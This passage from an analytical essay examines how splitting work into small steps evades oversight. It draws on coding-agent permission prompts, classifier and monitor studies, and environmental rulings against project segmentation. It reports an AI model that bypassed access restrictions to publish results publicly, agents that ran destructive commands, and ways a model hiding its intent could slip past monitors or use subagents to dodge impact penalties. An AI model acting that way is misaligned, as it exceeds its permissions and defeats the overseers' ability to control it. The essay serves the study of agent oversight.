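| Switching a million users to a flawless update, with the old version one click away | Yes | No | Yes |
| Printing a stray letter after a program's name | No | Yes | Yes |
| Deleting the only copy of an unwanted note, as its owner asked | Yes | Yes | No |

The stray letter was one of the 19 faults. Bun printed "oxfmtr" instead of "oxfmt" because the new code misread an instruction about text colour.

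Every legal move in the Towers of Hanoi is small and reversible, so the experiment could test only correctness. Meyerson and colleagues chose to allow no errors, partly because some safety-critical systems can't tolerate any. By that standard, Sumner's rewrite failed at least 19 times. The project still succeeded because people could find and fix most of the faults afterwards. The number of errors a project can have and still succeed therefore depends heavily on how many of its steps are reversible.

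In the rewrite, too, each of the three properties had a different source. Tests and reviewers made the code more likely to be correct. Version control, which keeps earlier versions of every file, made most steps reversible. Each step had little impact because the work took place on a branch, a separate copy of the project that no user was running.

This last point matters for the impact checks in earlier sections. Before the merge, the branch received 6,502 sets of changes. A measure based on effects on Bun's users would have given almost every one an impact of zero, and a running total would also have stayed near zero. Inaction rollouts wouldn't have helped, because an unmerged branch has no effect that users would notice. An attainable-utility measure might have registered some impact, since each set of changes brought the team closer to being able to replace Bun, but it wouldn't have shown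 whether replacing Bun was a good idea.

### The step that commits the whole

Nearly all of the rewrite's effect on users depended on a few decisions at the end. A committing step puts the accumulated work into effect, such as releasing a program or switching a company to a new database. In Armstrong's asteroid example, the committing step is firing the laser, which would have the same effect if a thousand AIs had each supplied one digit of the aim. Splitting the preparation into more steps makes each of those steps smaller but doesn't shrink the committing step.

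On 14 May, Sumner was confident enough to merge the code and "commit to the rewrite", but not to release it. The new version first went to people who had chosen to try Bun's test builds. On 17 June, Anthropic released a version of its coding agent, Claude Code, that ran on the new Bun. Willison (2026) checked this independently, found the names of 563 Rust source files inside Claude Code, and concluded in a blog post that the rewrite was already running on millions of devices. As of 19 July, Bun 1.4.0 still had no general release.

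A staged release like this is the best objection to the idea that committing steps can't be divided. It reduces the harm from a fault that shows up early, but early users may not reveal a rare one. If a fault affects 1 user in 100,000, a trial with 10,000 users has only about a 10% chance of including anyone affected, while a release to 10 million would affect about 100 people. Staging also requires a project whose effects can be divided among separate users or places. Deflecting an asteroid with a laser may not divide this way, and opening a bridge doesn't, because even the first traffic has to cross the whole span.

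Even with a staged release, each user switches completely, and the team still has to decide which version to maintain. Sumner had considered replacing Bun piece by piece, with old and new code running together for a time. He chose one large switch instead because he thought the temporary code needed to connect the two would make the project more painful in the meantime and might never be removed.

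Cheaper rewriting may make some commitments easier to reverse. Sumner says that until very recently, a project like Bun could choose its programming language only once. His rewrite would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's listed prices, so a company that regretted such a switch might be able to afford to go back. But going back wouldn't recover data users had lost in a crash, or undo decisions other companies had made because they expected the new version to stay.

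Drexler's proposal fits this pattern fairly well, because he wants strong human oversight of medical research mostly at committing steps, which are often easier to recognise than a gradual build-up. A check that limits the impact of each step would have let the 6,502 changes through but could have stopped the merge or the release. The person deciding would have faced more than a million lines, too many for any reviewer to read, and would have had to rely on what the smaller checks had already found.

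Irreversible steps can also come early. Within minutes of starting, a copy of Claude ran the one-line command that discards unsaved work. Sumner could resume the translation, but the same command can destroy days of work if nobody has saved it elsewhere.

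## Approving a coding agent's actions one by one

A permission prompt could have stopped that command before it ran. Coding agents can edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer, and until recently they usually asked the user first. Unlike a low rating under MONA, the user's refusal blocks the action itself. But each prompt covers only one step, and users approve nearly all prompts.

### What triggers a prompt

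Anthropic's *Permission modes*, part of the documentation for Claude Code, describes a Manual mode in which the agent asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) or reach the network. It can read the project's files without asking. The prompt shows the command and a short description of its purpose. In one example from Anthropic, the agent wants to run a project's tests with the command `npm test`, and the user can answer:

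- yes
- yes, and don't ask again for commands that start with `npm test`
- yes, and switch to auto mode
- no.

The user can attach a comment to a plain yes or no, so a refusal can include a correction.

After the second answer, Claude Code saves the permission as a rule for all future sessions in the same code repository. (Permission to edit files lasts only until the session ends.) The rule matches the text of the command, so it still applies after somebody changes the tests that the command runs.

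A standing permission can also cover more than the user saw. If the user approves two commands joined together and chooses not to be asked again, Claude Code saves a separate rule for each command that needed approval. The agent can then run each of those commands alone or joined to other permitted commands.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, asks for approval less often. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted area that the operating system enforces. Inside it, the agent can edit files and run commands without asking. By default, it asks before editing anything outside the project folder or using the network. It also asks before taking any action that a connected app labels as destructive.

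Claude Code no longer usually starts by asking the user to approve actions one by one either. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers, and current versions start interactive terminal sessions in it on every plan. In auto mode, a second AI model called the classifier reviews actions in the user's place. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

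### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. Neither post explains which users or dates its figure covers, so the difference may not be a trend.

Users can approve nearly every command and still be reviewing carefully, because most commands are harmless and should be approved. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes an illustrative sample of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI. Of these, 720 went beyond the sandbox and would have interrupted a user. An automatic reviewer refused 7 of the 720. If it was right every time, a careful person would have approved about 99% of the prompts.

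Anthropic tested whether people pay attention to approval prompts by planting a clearly dangerous command partway through each session with 1,053 paid professional testers. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Approving the command had no effect. They refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

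The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers blocked only 6 that the classifier had allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the number blocked from the classifier's 937 to 943.

The testers had none of their own work at risk, so they may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic was also testing its own product. Even so, the testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, so real users could do much better and still miss most of them.

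Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model classified 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval as containing serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

The fall from 17% to 5% matters for any attempt to make work safer by dividing it into smaller steps. Smaller steps give a person more chances to notice a problem, but they also produce more prompts. If an agent's plan contains five clearly dangerous commands and the user has an independent 13.6% chance of catching each one, the chance of stopping at least one is about 52%. If the chance of catching each one is 5%, the chance of stopping at least one is about 23%.

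### Fewer approvals with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and Anthropic's API. It measured how often all users who had signed up after 19 September 2025 let Claude Code run without any manual approval. New users did this in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Blockchain News reports that the share rose above 40% by the time users had reached 750 sessions.

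Growing trust in the agent could explain this, but Manual mode was the default at the time, and Anthropic notes that some users may have just been adjusting the settings to suit themselves. The most experienced group is also unusual, because anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time the study came out in February 2026 must have averaged about five a day.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to Blockchain News. They seem to have switched from approving each action in advance to watching the agent and stepping in. This takes less effort, but an interruption comes too late if the action is both quick and irreversible.

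By June 2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts and most safety checks. Anthropic also found from settings files that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing permission for shell commands; 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules almost as broad. Many users had therefore largely stopped approving actions one by one before the default changed.

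### Reviewing the finished work

People can instead let the agent work and then check the result. Programmers usually do this through pull requests, sets of proposed changes that a colleague can examine before they become part of the main code. Reviewing them takes time too, and AI can produce changes faster than people can read them, as in the extreme case of the million-line Bun rewrite.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer had set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with the help of AI. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025. (This comparison covers the 564 developers with at least three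 active months.)

The evidence suggests that developers did not split the same work into more pieces to meet such a target. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell.

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company made up most of the difference with automated review.

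| Share of pull requests | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Over the same period, the merge rate fell only from 91% to 85%, and reverts, which undo an earlier change, became a slightly smaller share of pull requests. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That seems right, since a lot of obviously broken code would probably have led to more reverts.

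These rates are a much weaker measure of how good the reviews were. The merge rate records what reviewers decided, so it can stay the same while they check less. A revert happens only if somebody notices a fault, traces it to a particular change, and removes that change instead of patching it. The revert rate therefore leaves out undiscovered security holes and code that works but will be hard to maintain. Even at a constant revert rate, three times as many pull requests mean three times as many reverts.

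He and colleagues also found signs that reviewers examined AI-written code rather than just approving it. Compared with other pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely to get a human review and received about 9% more comments, after adjusting for size. By the end, about 90% of all pull requests were labelled this way, so the decline in human review affected nearly all the code the company produced.

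Evidence from other projects is mixed. In 332 active repositories, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found human review rates 3 to 12 percentage points lower for AI pull requests. It found no consistent gap when weighting the rates by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for much of the difference. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that in open-source projects, most pull requests that people made with AI closed without an explicit review.

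### From single actions to whole sequences

In July 2026 OpenAI described a model that had worked for long periods without supervision and had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. During limited use inside the company, it behaved in ways that OpenAI's tests hadn't revealed. In one case, its instructions were to post some results only to an internal chat, but it got around the restrictions on outside access and published them on a public website. After incidents like this, OpenAI suspended internal access to the model.

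OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains why checking single actions was no longer enough. Such checks block forbidden actions and prompt the user about sensitive ones. But a model that works for days can make many attempts and learn which actions get through. A sequence of individually acceptable actions may then lead to something nobody would have approved.

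Often, steps are dangerous only in combination. Deleting old backups to free up space can be routine, and so can restructuring a database. But if an agent does both and the restructuring fails, the data may be unrecoverable. People can also misuse an AI by splitting a harmful task into requests that are harmless on their own.

OpenAI added a monitor that examines everything the agent has done so far in a session. It can pause the work and alert the user, who can let the agent continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also trained the model to remember its instructions better over long sessions and made its actions easier for users to inspect.

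OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI gives no catch rates, and a test built from past failures can't show how the monitor would handle new kinds of failure.

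Such a monitor assesses the purpose of the steps, while a running total measures their combined impact. But the monitor can misjudge that purpose, especially if the agent is hiding it.

Some checks on single actions already take account of earlier ones. Claude Code's classifier receives the user's messages and most of the agent's previous actions, but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. Trębacz and colleagues say the Codex reviewer doesn't protect against a model that hides its intentions, because it examines only requests to leave the sandbox, and such a model could make those look harmless.

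### Plans, points of no return and early corrections

A user can approve a plan before the agent starts. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent normally explores the project and writes a proposal, but can't edit the code until the user accepts it. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual actions. These rejections suggest that users read the plans, but many may be requests for changes, so the 39% doesn't measure how many bad plans users catch. A plan also lets the user judge the whole project, which the self-torturer never had the chance to do.

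But the agent may discover halfway through that the plan won't work, or lose track of what the user said. In auto mode, the classifier enforces limits the user has stated, such as "don't push", but Anthropic warns that such a limit can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space, so a saved rule is more reliable. Approving a plan therefore works best with a later check on whether the agent is still following it.

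Another option is to ask users only at committing steps and before irreversible actions, so that they face fewer questions and each one matters more. By default, Claude Code's classifier blocks releasing to live systems, destroying files that existed before the session, and merging a pull request that no human has approved.

It is hard to recognise these steps and to know whether the user has agreed to them. A gradual build-up may not even contain an irreversible step. Anthropic tested an earlier version of the classifier on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted, and it missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to.

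Reviewing the accumulated result requires no forecast, because the reviewer can examine what the agent made. This works well for code on a separate branch, as long as somebody has time to read it, but it can't recall an email or restore data the agent has deleted.

Step-by-step approval lets the user stop a mistake early. In one incident described by Anthropic, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. A prompt showing the job's full name would have given the user a chance to notice the mistake. Early correction also saves work. If an agent misunderstands its task at the third step, a user who notices at once loses a few minutes of work, while one who checks the next morning may lose a whole night's.

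This is a good reason to keep manual approval for short, risky tasks where the user knows what each command should do. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action carefully, and it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

For long projects, it seems better to combine a plan that a person has approved, a sandbox for reversible work, a monitor for the whole sequence, and human decisions at the steps that are hard to undo. Automatic review can keep the questions few enough for people to read properly. In OpenAI's sample, it left the user with 3 interruptions instead of 720, but the user never saw the 713 actions that the automatic reviewer approved.

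## Laws against splitting a project to avoid review

Environmental regulators have dealt with splitting for decades because many of their rules depend on a project's size. A large project usually needs an environmental study before it can be approved, while a small one may not. A developer can therefore avoid the study by presenting one large project as several small ones. The same damage can also build up when many landowners carry out projects without coordinating. Courts in Europe and the United States have had to decide when separate projects should count as one.

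### Bogs, forests and limestone in Ireland

A European directive of 1985 requires member states to assess any project that is likely to have significant effects on the environment because of its nature, size or location. For many types of project, states may set thresholds to decide which ones need an assessment. Ireland set its thresholds by area alone: 50 hectares for extracting peat, 70 for planting new forest and 100 for converting land to another use. (A hectare is 10,000 square metres.)

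The European Commission, which enforces EU law, took Ireland to court over these thresholds. In *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (1999), the European Court of Justice ruled against Ireland for two reasons. The thresholds depended on size alone, even though a small project can do serious damage in a sensitive place. Ireland also hadn't made sure that developers couldn't get round the thresholds by splitting their projects.

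The forest threshold included a rule against splitting. Applicants had to add the new planting to any adjacent land that they, or someone acting for them, had planted in the previous three years. This running total covered only one applicant, one stretch of land and three years. The Commission pointed out that several developers could plant a whole protected site if each stayed within the limit. Pettigo Plateau, a bog that was one of the sites it was worried about, covers about 2,097 hectares. In principle, thirty developers could have planted 69.9 hectares each and covered all of it without the threshold requiring an assessment.

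A survey in the Burren, an area of limestone pavement in County Clare, found 59 recently cleared sites. They covered 256 hectares in total but averaged just over 4 hectares each, far below the threshold of 100 hectares. Bulldozers had levelled the limestone, and ancient field systems and holy wells had disappeared. Ireland replied that the cleared land was a very small part of the Burren's roughly 30,000 hectares. The court still held that the projects, considered together, were likely to have significant effects.

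Ireland didn't deny that no peat project had ever had an assessment, even though machines had made small-scale extraction much more intensive. At Clonfinane Bog in County Tipperary, extraction began in 1994 on less than 50 hectares. It covered more than 50 hectares by 1996, when someone first asked whether it needed an assessment.

Ireland also argued that the Commission hadn't proved that anyone had misused the thresholds. The court answered that the fault was in the wording of the Irish law. The directive is meant to prevent damage, so the Commission didn't have to wait for damage to happen.

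If a threshold in practice exempts every project of a certain type, the court requires the state to show that the exempted projects are unlikely to have significant effects together, not just individually. If 200 landowners might each clear 4 hectares, the state has to consider the effect of clearing 800 hectares. A designer setting the limit for a step check could similarly consider the combined effect of all the steps the limit would let through.

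The Commission lost its argument about intensive sheep grazing, which it said was seriously degrading 60,000 hectares in the west of Ireland. Ireland answered that making farmers ask permission every time they wanted more sheep would be absurd. The court accepted that unrestrained growth in sheep farming might harm the environment, but found that the Commission hadn't shown that sheep farming as practised in Ireland was a "project" under the directive. A rule that adds up the effects of projects therefore misses damage from steps too ordinary to count as projects.

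Ireland later lowered its thresholds for forests and peat, according to Land Portal, a website about land policy. The European Commission has since decided to take Ireland back to court over its environmental assessments, including those for peat extraction.

### Thirteen kilometres of a long railway

Splitting can also make a project look like a different kind of project. The same directive requires an assessment for every long-distance railway line, whatever its size. Spain was adding a second track to 13.2 km of the railway between Valencia and Tarragona, and moving 7.64 km of this section up to 800 metres west to bypass the town of Benicasim. It carried out no assessment of the project, partly because it argued that a line between two neighbouring towns isn't a long-distance line.

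In *Commission of the European Communities v Kingdom of Spain* (2004), the European Court of Justice rejected this argument because the 13.2 km section was part of a 251 km railway from Valencia to Tarragona. If Spain were right, a government could avoid any assessment of a long railway by dividing it into short sections.

Under the ruling, the length of the whole 251 km line determined whether Spain had to do an assessment, but the assessment itself could cover a much smaller area. The Commission confirmed that its case concerned only the 13.2 km section. This makes the rule less burdensome than it first appears, but an assessment of one section may miss the combined effects of the sections.

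Spain also argued that it had already done enough, because officials had assessed the bypass when they revised Benicasim's town plan and had held a public inquiry into a viaduct about 750 metres long. The court replied that the plan covered only the town's territory and that the public received the information about the viaduct only after work had begun. It considered Spain's claim of good faith irrelevant.

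### Four upgrades to one pipeline

In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the effects of projects that they build, fund or approve. An agency can start with a short assessment and must write a full environmental impact statement only if it expects significant effects. If a developer splits a project, the effects of each part may look insignificant, so the agency doesn't write the full statement.

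National rules issued in 1978, which still applied in the pipeline case described below, told agencies to consider three kinds of action together:

- **Connected actions** trigger one another, can't go ahead without one another, or are interdependent parts of a larger action that justifies them.
- **Cumulative actions** have significant effects when combined with other proposed actions.
- **Similar actions** have something in common, such as their timing or location, that makes it sensible to study them together.

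Courts also developed a test for when an agency may review one section of a larger scheme alone. In *Taxpayers Watchdog v. Stanley*, a 1987 case about a subway, the court allowed this because the section had logical end points, would be useful even if nobody built the rest, left other options open, and didn't commit federal money to related projects. The last two conditions guard against a first section that makes later ones hard to refuse.

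The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, dealt with both sets of criteria in *Delaware Riverkeeper Network v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2014). The commission, known as FERC, approves gas pipelines that cross state lines. The Tennessee Gas Pipeline Company was upgrading the eastern part of a pipeline that carries gas from Pennsylvania to New Jersey. It laid a wider pipe beside the old one and applied for permission in four parts.

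| Project | New pipe | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| 300 Line Project | About 130 miles | Approved May 2010, finished November 2011 |
| Northeast Supply Diversification Project | 6.8 miles | Application November 2010 |
| Northeast Upgrade Project | About 40 miles | Application March 2011, approved May 2012 |
| MPP Project | 7.9 miles | Application December 2011 |

The first project left seven gaps in the new pipe, and the other three filled them. FERC assessed the third project without considering the others and found no significant impact. The environmental groups that sued said the third project had cleared 265 acres of forest and the four together had permanently removed 628.

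FERC argued that it could divide the pipeline where it did because no end point was more logical than another. The court replied that by this reasoning FERC could have approved the pipeline in one-foot sections. FERC also argued that each project was useful by itself because it had its own contracts with customers. But the company had to find customers before it could build any section, so even a hundred-yard section could have had its own contracts. All the gas went through all four parts.

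The company's finances were better evidence of whether the projects were independent. The first project added capacity for 350,000 dekatherms of gas a day (a dekatherm is about 1,000 cubic feet) with 130 miles of pipe. The third added 636,000 with only 40 miles of pipe and some work on the compressors, about six times as much per mile. FERC explained in its approval that the first project had made the third much cheaper, and the company had asked to combine the costs of both in its prices, even though it had applied for permission to build them as separate projects.

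Finally, the court agreed with FERC that an agency doesn't have to review projects that nobody has proposed yet. But the first project was still under construction when the company applied for the third, and FERC's reviews of the other two overlapped with its review of the third. The court added that if the first project had already been in service for ten years, it and the third could have counted as independent.

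Tennessee Gas said it hadn't known at the start that it would end up upgrading the whole line. The court said this might be true, but the important question was whether FERC could ignore the connection between the projects once it was reviewing the third one. The rule against splitting, which American lawyers call the segmentation rule, therefore applies whether or not the company planned the large project from the start. The two European rulings didn't depend on bad intentions either.

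The court sent the case back to FERC in June 2014, after the company had built much of the new pipe. Judge Brown, who agreed with the result, wrote that the ruling on segmentation could now lead only to a better study of cumulative impacts. She would have decided the case on cumulative impacts alone, which Judge Silberman also considered the stronger ground.

In a cumulative study, the agency treats the project as separate but estimates its combined effect with other past, present and foreseeable projects that affect the same area. The agency doesn't have to decide whether several upgrades are really one project, so the method is useful when the links between steps are unclear.

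### The American position since 2025

The American rules became much weaker in 2025, when the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. The case concerned a planned 88-mile railway that would connect the oilfields of Utah's Uinta Basin to the national network. The federal board that approves railways had written an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages, but the D.C. Circuit rejected it because it didn't fully analyse the extra oil drilling and refining that the railway might lead to.

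All eight justices who took part ruled for the railway, and five of them joined the main opinion. It held that an agency has to study the effects of the project it is deciding on, but not those of other projects that are separate in time or place, even if they are foreseeable and wouldn't happen without the first. In this case, other agencies would be responsible for approving the drilling and refining. *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* (Kranz and Perls, 2025) emphasises the ruling's other main point, that courts must give agencies substantial deference when reviewing these studies.

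The ruling doesn't allow agencies to divide projects however they like. In the opinion's example, a housing development is built next to a ski resort at the same time as the resort, and the agency has to decide whether the two are a single project within its authority. The opinion says there may be a grey area, but a court should accept the agency's answer if it is reasonable, even if the judges would have given a different one. Even if the study is inadequate, the court may leave the approval in place unless there is reason to think that a better study might have changed the agency's decision.

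The White House's Council on Environmental Quality has also withdrawn the national rules on which actions to consider together. A 2020 revision had already dropped cumulative and similar actions from the list, leaving only connected ones. The council withdrew all its NEPA regulations in an interim rule, *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025), which took effect on 11 April 2025, and it made the change final, without amendments, on 8 January 2026. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the council concluded that it had no authority to issue regulations that bind other agencies, and each agency's own procedures are now the main framework.

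The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker* records that FERC and several government departments published new NEPA rules in July 2025. Several agencies withdrew most or all of their binding regulations and said they would use non-binding guidance instead.

Some protection against splitting probably remains, because part of it predates the withdrawn rules. In *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), two years before the council issued its rules, the Supreme Court interpreted NEPA itself to require that an agency consider proposals together if they are before it at the same time and will have a combined effect on a region. The case for reviewing the four pipeline projects together would still be strong, since one company was building them on one line and one agency was reviewing them. But FERC could probably defend separate reviews more easily today if it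 gave a reasonable explanation when it divided the projects, which it failed to do in 2012.

### Buying competitors one at a time

Competition law has a similar problem when a company buys many small rivals. Each purchase may be too small to require reporting, or may add too little to the company's market share to cause concern, but the series can leave customers with hardly any choice. The US government's 2023 Merger Guidelines therefore say that when a merger is part of a series, the competition agencies may examine the whole series. In February 2025, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that the guidelines would stay in force under the new administration.

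The FTC had already challenged such a series in court. In September 2023, it sued U.S. Anesthesia Partners and Welsh Carson, the investment firm that had set it up, accusing them of buying more than a dozen anaesthesia practices in Texas to dominate the market and raise prices. In May 2024, a judge allowed the case against U.S. Anesthesia Partners to continue but dismissed the claims against Welsh Carson, which by then held only a minority stake. Welsh Carson settled with the FTC in January 2025.

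Many of the purchases presumably made business sense individually, since a practice earns money whether or not its new owner buys another. The test of independent usefulness that exposed the pipeline would therefore help little here. The concern is the owner's growing share of one market, which a regulator can measure without deciding where one project ends and the next begins.

### What makes several steps one project

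These cases use five kinds of link between steps, and each of them misses something.

| Link between the steps | Where it mattered | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The same person controls them | Ireland's forest rule | Thirty developers who each plant a little |
| They are physically connected | The pipeline and the Spanish railway | The 59 separate sites in the Burren |
| They happen close together in time | Ireland's three-year limit and FERC's overlapping reviews | A developer who waits |
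| They serve a common purpose | The Spanish section, as part of a long-distance line | Changes that nobody planned as a whole |
| They are of little use separately | The pipeline | Steps that are each worth taking anyway |

A fixed rule is easier to get round than a judgement based on several links between projects. Under Ireland's forest rule, a developer could plant 70 hectares, wait just over three years and plant another 70 next to them. Turner's impact budget has the same weakness if the agent clears its record too often. The D.C. Circuit set no time limit and treated timing as evidence of whether the projects were independent. A company trying to avoid review therefore couldn't know exactly how long to wait, but the same uncertainty is a disadvantage for honest companies.

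The last row of the table separates two problems raised by earlier examples. A single span of a bridge is useless without the others, so a reviewer who asks whether it has any independent use will quickly find the larger project. The self-torturer's steps would pass that test, because each one earns him $10,000 whether or not he takes another. So would the cleared fields in the Burren, each of which gave somebody more pasture. For such changes, reviewers need to add up the effects on one area, one market or one person, whatever the reason for each step.

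None of these laws or rulings concerns AI, so applying them to an AI agent's actions is an inference. The most useful idea may be the Irish rule that land somebody else planted on the applicant's behalf counts towards the applicant's total. Armstrong's agent escapes its penalty by building a subagent, and researchers have struggled to define what a subagent is. The Irish rule avoids this problem because it depends on whom the work was done for. An overseer could similarly count everything done on an agent's behalf towards that agent's total, including work by programs it started or services it hired. This would require reliable records of who started what, and an agent that wanted to hide a connection might keep it out of them.

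The criteria for treating steps as one project would also have to suit an agent's work. Access to the same database or account might replace physical connection. The time window might have to extend well beyond one session, because the agent or another copy of it can continue a project a week later. The test of independent usefulness may carry over most easily. For example, if a coding agent creates an administrator account that its task doesn't need, a reviewer can ask what the account is for.

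### Where to stop adding

The main objection to these rules is that almost every project is connected to others. A new road makes other roads more useful, and a railway may lead to oil wells, refineries and towns. If an agency has to consider all of them before it approves the first, it may never approve anything, even harmless projects. In the railway case, the Supreme Court's majority complained that opponents had used NEPA to cause so much delay and expense that some railways, wind farms and housing developments were never built.

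Ireland raised a version of this objection on behalf of people who cut small amounts of turf from bogs for their own use. It argued that requiring an assessment would end the practice, because the assessment would cost more than the turf was worth. The European Court of Justice didn't require an assessment for every small project, and said Ireland could have set several thresholds, with lower ones for sensitive places or more harmful kinds of work. A state can also exempt small projects altogether if their combined effect is harmless.

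American courts have limited aggregation in other ways. In an earlier case about widening a highway near Washington, the D.C. Circuit ruled that an agency doesn't have to review every part of a road network together. Each road helps traffic on the others, so if that were enough to link them, no road project would count as independent. The court explained in the pipeline case that this reasoning doesn't apply to a single line with no branches. The Supreme Court's limit is broader and lets the agency draw any reasonable and "manageable line" around the project.

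These replies show that courts can limit aggregation, but they don't provide a general rule for where to stop. If every connection counts, a 40-mile pipeline becomes part of the whole gas industry, but if a separate contract is enough to make a project independent, the company can divide the pipeline into hundred-yard pieces. The D.C. Circuit's approach seems better to me for preventing deliberate splitting, because it makes the agency explain why it divided the project where it did. The Supreme Court's approach is more predictable for developers, but it depends on agencies wanting to find the connections.

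Combining harmless steps by mistake is less serious under NEPA than it is for Turner's agent. The agent has no reason to continue a project that exceeds its budget, however valuable the project is. Under NEPA, a finding of significant effects leads only to a fuller study, and the agency may approve the project anyway. The mistake therefore causes delay and expense but doesn't forbid the work. Congress limited that delay and expense in 2023 by requiring agencies to finish an impact statement within two years and generally keep it to 150 pages.
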